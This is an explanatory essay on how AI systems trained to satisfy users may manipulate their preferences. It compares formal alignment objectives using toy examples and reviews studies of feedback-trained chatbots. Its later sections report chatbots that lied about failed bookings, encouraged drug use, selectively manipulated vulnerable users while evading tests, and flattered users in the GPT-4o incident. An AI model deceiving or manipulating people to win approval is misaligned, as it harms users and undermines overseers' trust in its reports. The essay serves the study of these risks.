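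In their main example, an assistant can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Action | Reward by natural Bob | Reward by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

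Suppose the episode lasts three steps and Bob's current reward function scores each one. Doing nothing throughout earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the assistant converts him. With only two steps, it would leave him alone, because converting him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. If the function Bob ends up with scores every step, the assistant converts him even in a one-step episode, because that earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10. If his initial function scores every step, the assistant does nothing. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, scoring by his initial function would lead the assistant to keep him one.

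### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of what to optimise. "Inaction" here means a policy that always does nothing.

| Notion | What it optimises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person's function at that step | Converts Bob once the episode is long enough |
| Final reward | All steps, scored by the function the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
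| Initial reward | All steps, scored by the function the person starts with | Locks in early preferences, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts | Each step, scored by the functions the person would probably have had under inaction | Gives up on improving those preferences, and may still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's functions as they would be under inaction | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
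| Myopic reward | The next step alone, scored by the current function | Ignores later harm, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one function the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which function is correct |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable function ranks below inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one function without a loss for another | Often permits only inaction |

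Optimising the initial reward function fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life. An assistant that optimises his initial function persuades him to become a poet and remain one, though by then he scores every step at −10. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so the natural-shifts assistant uses the same function and also makes him a poet.

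Myopic reward fails with clickbait, which scores well now but makes users trust the recommender less later. A longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, but it would also make converting Bob worthwhile. A system's horizon isn't always clear, either. A recommender may choose videos one at a time, each for its predicted effect on total viewing time for the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are good enough, repeated retraining leads such a recommender to the policy that maximizes total viewing time over the whole session.

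ParetoUD does better when all of a person's possible selves agree on something. Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but in Taylor's case it fails the efficiency condition. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore isn't quite right to object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, making it nearly trivial. The objection still matters in practice, because real people's possible selves will rarely agree as clearly as Taylor's do.

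### Eight failures and one broader argument

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious, which suggests to them that no straightforward solution may exist. They don't prove this for every possible notion, so a ninth might do better. A single counterexample shows that a notion isn't safe everywhere, but not how often it fails. Their verdicts also depend on moral judgement. They label each optimal policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and accept that readers may object. For example, someone who thinks Derek should get to be a poet will count fewer failures.

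The paper proves a theorem about real-time reward in deterministic settings with finitely many states and two reward functions, where a change to the person can't be reversed. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, every optimal policy for a long enough horizon changes the person.

Bob's story can be retold with the same numbers to make a broader argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energized. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the mathematical structure can't do both, because the two cases have the same structure.

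This argument covers far more than eight rules, but it assumes those two moral judgements and doesn't cover rules that consider what the actions stand for. The paper goes too far when it says that any choice of U must fail if the agent might face either case, since U could treat conspiracy theories and exercise differently. Carroll and colleagues grant elsewhere that a designer can easily write such a rule for toy examples. On a social media platform, the designer would have to judge every hobby, holiday destination and political party that the system might steer people towards.

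### How the eight compare with the formal properties

Final reward is riggable because the agent can choose which function it will end up with. Real-time reward is riggable too, if we add the functions used at each step into a single function of the whole history. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points either way, but over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The agent therefore sacrifices reward with certainty to be judged by someone who gives everything higher scores.

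Initial reward is uninfluenceable because the reward function is already fixed when the agent starts. Privileged reward is also uninfluenceable if the designer fixes the function beforehand. Myopic reward is uninfluenceable within each step, but what the agent does in one step can change the function that scores the next. Natural shifts is the closest to counterfactual reward learning, since it applies the default-policy construction at each step, with inaction as the default.

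Yet the initial reward and natural shifts objectives both make Derek an unhappy poet. The change in his reward function is a side effect of giving him the career his original function favors, and the agent gains nothing from it. As with Holtman's smiling teacher, the harm comes through the history, not through what the agent learns. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as incentives for influence if every optimal policy produces them. Everitt and Hutter's causal diagrams capture only influence that helps the agent get reward, which is partly why the two approaches judge the same design differently.

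Constrained real-time reward resembles the CP constraint in value reinforcement learning, because it forbids policies that change the probabilities of the reward functions. Like unriggability, it permits the chess swap. Suppose a listener is equally likely to develop a taste for jazz or for rock. A recommender that always reversed the taste about to form would leave both probabilities at one half. It would gain from this if people tended to develop whichever taste was harder to satisfy where they lived. The paper's definition of influence compares only these probabilities, so the reversal wouldn't count as influence.

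Carroll and colleagues apply the word "uninfluenceable" to settings where no policy can alter how a person's reward function develops, whereas Armstrong and colleagues apply it to learning processes. An assistant that optimises Derek's initial function has an uninfluenceable learning process, even though Derek is easy to influence.

### Which preferences should count

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. In one version, the assistant has meanwhile soothed her worries about her health, because it learned that this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well.

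One argument for following Alice's initial preferences is that she foresaw this moment and tried to bind herself. Another is that they are the only preferences the assistant can't have shaped. But she may have had good reasons to change her mind since then. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies whole populations, warns that systems strongly aligned with people's historical preferences become more and more misaligned as their environment changes.

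The case for following her current preferences is that she is the one who will eat the meal and that overruling her is paternalistic. However, an assistant that adds up her satisfaction over time must assume that scores from different versions of Alice are comparable. If they aren't, it will favor whichever version gives the highest scores.

Alice's final preferences have the benefit of hindsight. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's test, which counts a nudge as legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that a manipulated person can pass this test, and proposes requiring the person's approval both before and after. The soothed Alice passes Paul and Sunstein's test, but fails Pettigrew's if her earlier self would have been horrified. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's idea to every reachable version of a person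 and to policies with many steps.

A designer could instead use the preferences Alice would have had if the assistant hadn't influenced her. The assistant then gains nothing by soothing her, and she can still change her mind for other reasons, such as a conversation with her doctor. But like the person who signs up to learn about jazz, Alice may want help to change, and the assistant would get no credit for helping her. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why a preference changed. A designer would follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that reflect well-formed preferences, and might ignore others.

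Kanwal and Tran doubt that designers can avoid influencing people's preferences at all, because people partly construct them while answering questions. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If so, a default policy that asks a question also helps to create the answer. They therefore propose to limit influence instead of removing it. One of their limits concerns conflict between a person's layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. If D_t measures this conflict at time t, the total over the episode must satisfy

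Σ_t γ^t · D_t ≤ ε

where γ can give less weight to later conflict and ε is the amount the designer will tolerate. Another limit caps how much the person, looking back at the end, would regret what happened.

The proposal is a sketch that leaves open how to measure D_t and how large ε should be. The regret limit alone would permit manipulation so thorough that nobody regrets it, so the proposal also relies on a limit on how far the agent may move people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran reject fixed preferences as the target, but within these limits their agent still maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being. It can't observe this directly, so, like a direct learner, it needs some account of how human data relate to well-being.

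### Language models trained on users' approval

Companies have a reason to train chatbots on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and was updated to make approved replies more likely. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two turns.

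Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed with users' views, however extreme.

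Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while behaving well with everybody else. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity didn't detect this. Adding safety data improved the test scores but otherwise didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips instead.

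The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad replies. In most settings, the chatbot exploited tendencies the users already had. The smoking example comes closer to changing the user, because the chatbot's advice affected what the user did, and the user's experience then affected later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, since a user who chose the harmful action always had a good experience.

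A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

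OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company released it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training signal it was meant to check.

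Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Although this model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher.

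In a small number of conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had sent personal messages written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these users still believed the theories. Judging the conversations by users' final verdicts would therefore count the regretted messages as failures, but most of the conspiracy theory cases as successes, as final reward does with Bob.

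Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell what users did next or whether Claude had changed their preferences. The high ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to let somebody else decide. The study shows that real users can approve of replies that influence them badly, but not that training on approval caused those replies.

Williams and colleagues didn't use an unriggable or uninfluenceable learning process, and neither OpenAI nor Sharma and colleagues describe one. One could call training on ratings uninfluenceable if the thumbs up itself is the goal, as with ρ\*. But if the ratings are meant to show what users want, the process is riggable, because a chatbot can improve its ratings by lying about a booking. These cases are therefore evidence of the incentive to influence feedback but don't test the remedies. A counterfactual learner might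 still lie if its default policy never lied, because users would have had no lies to object to, as with the drugged smiles.
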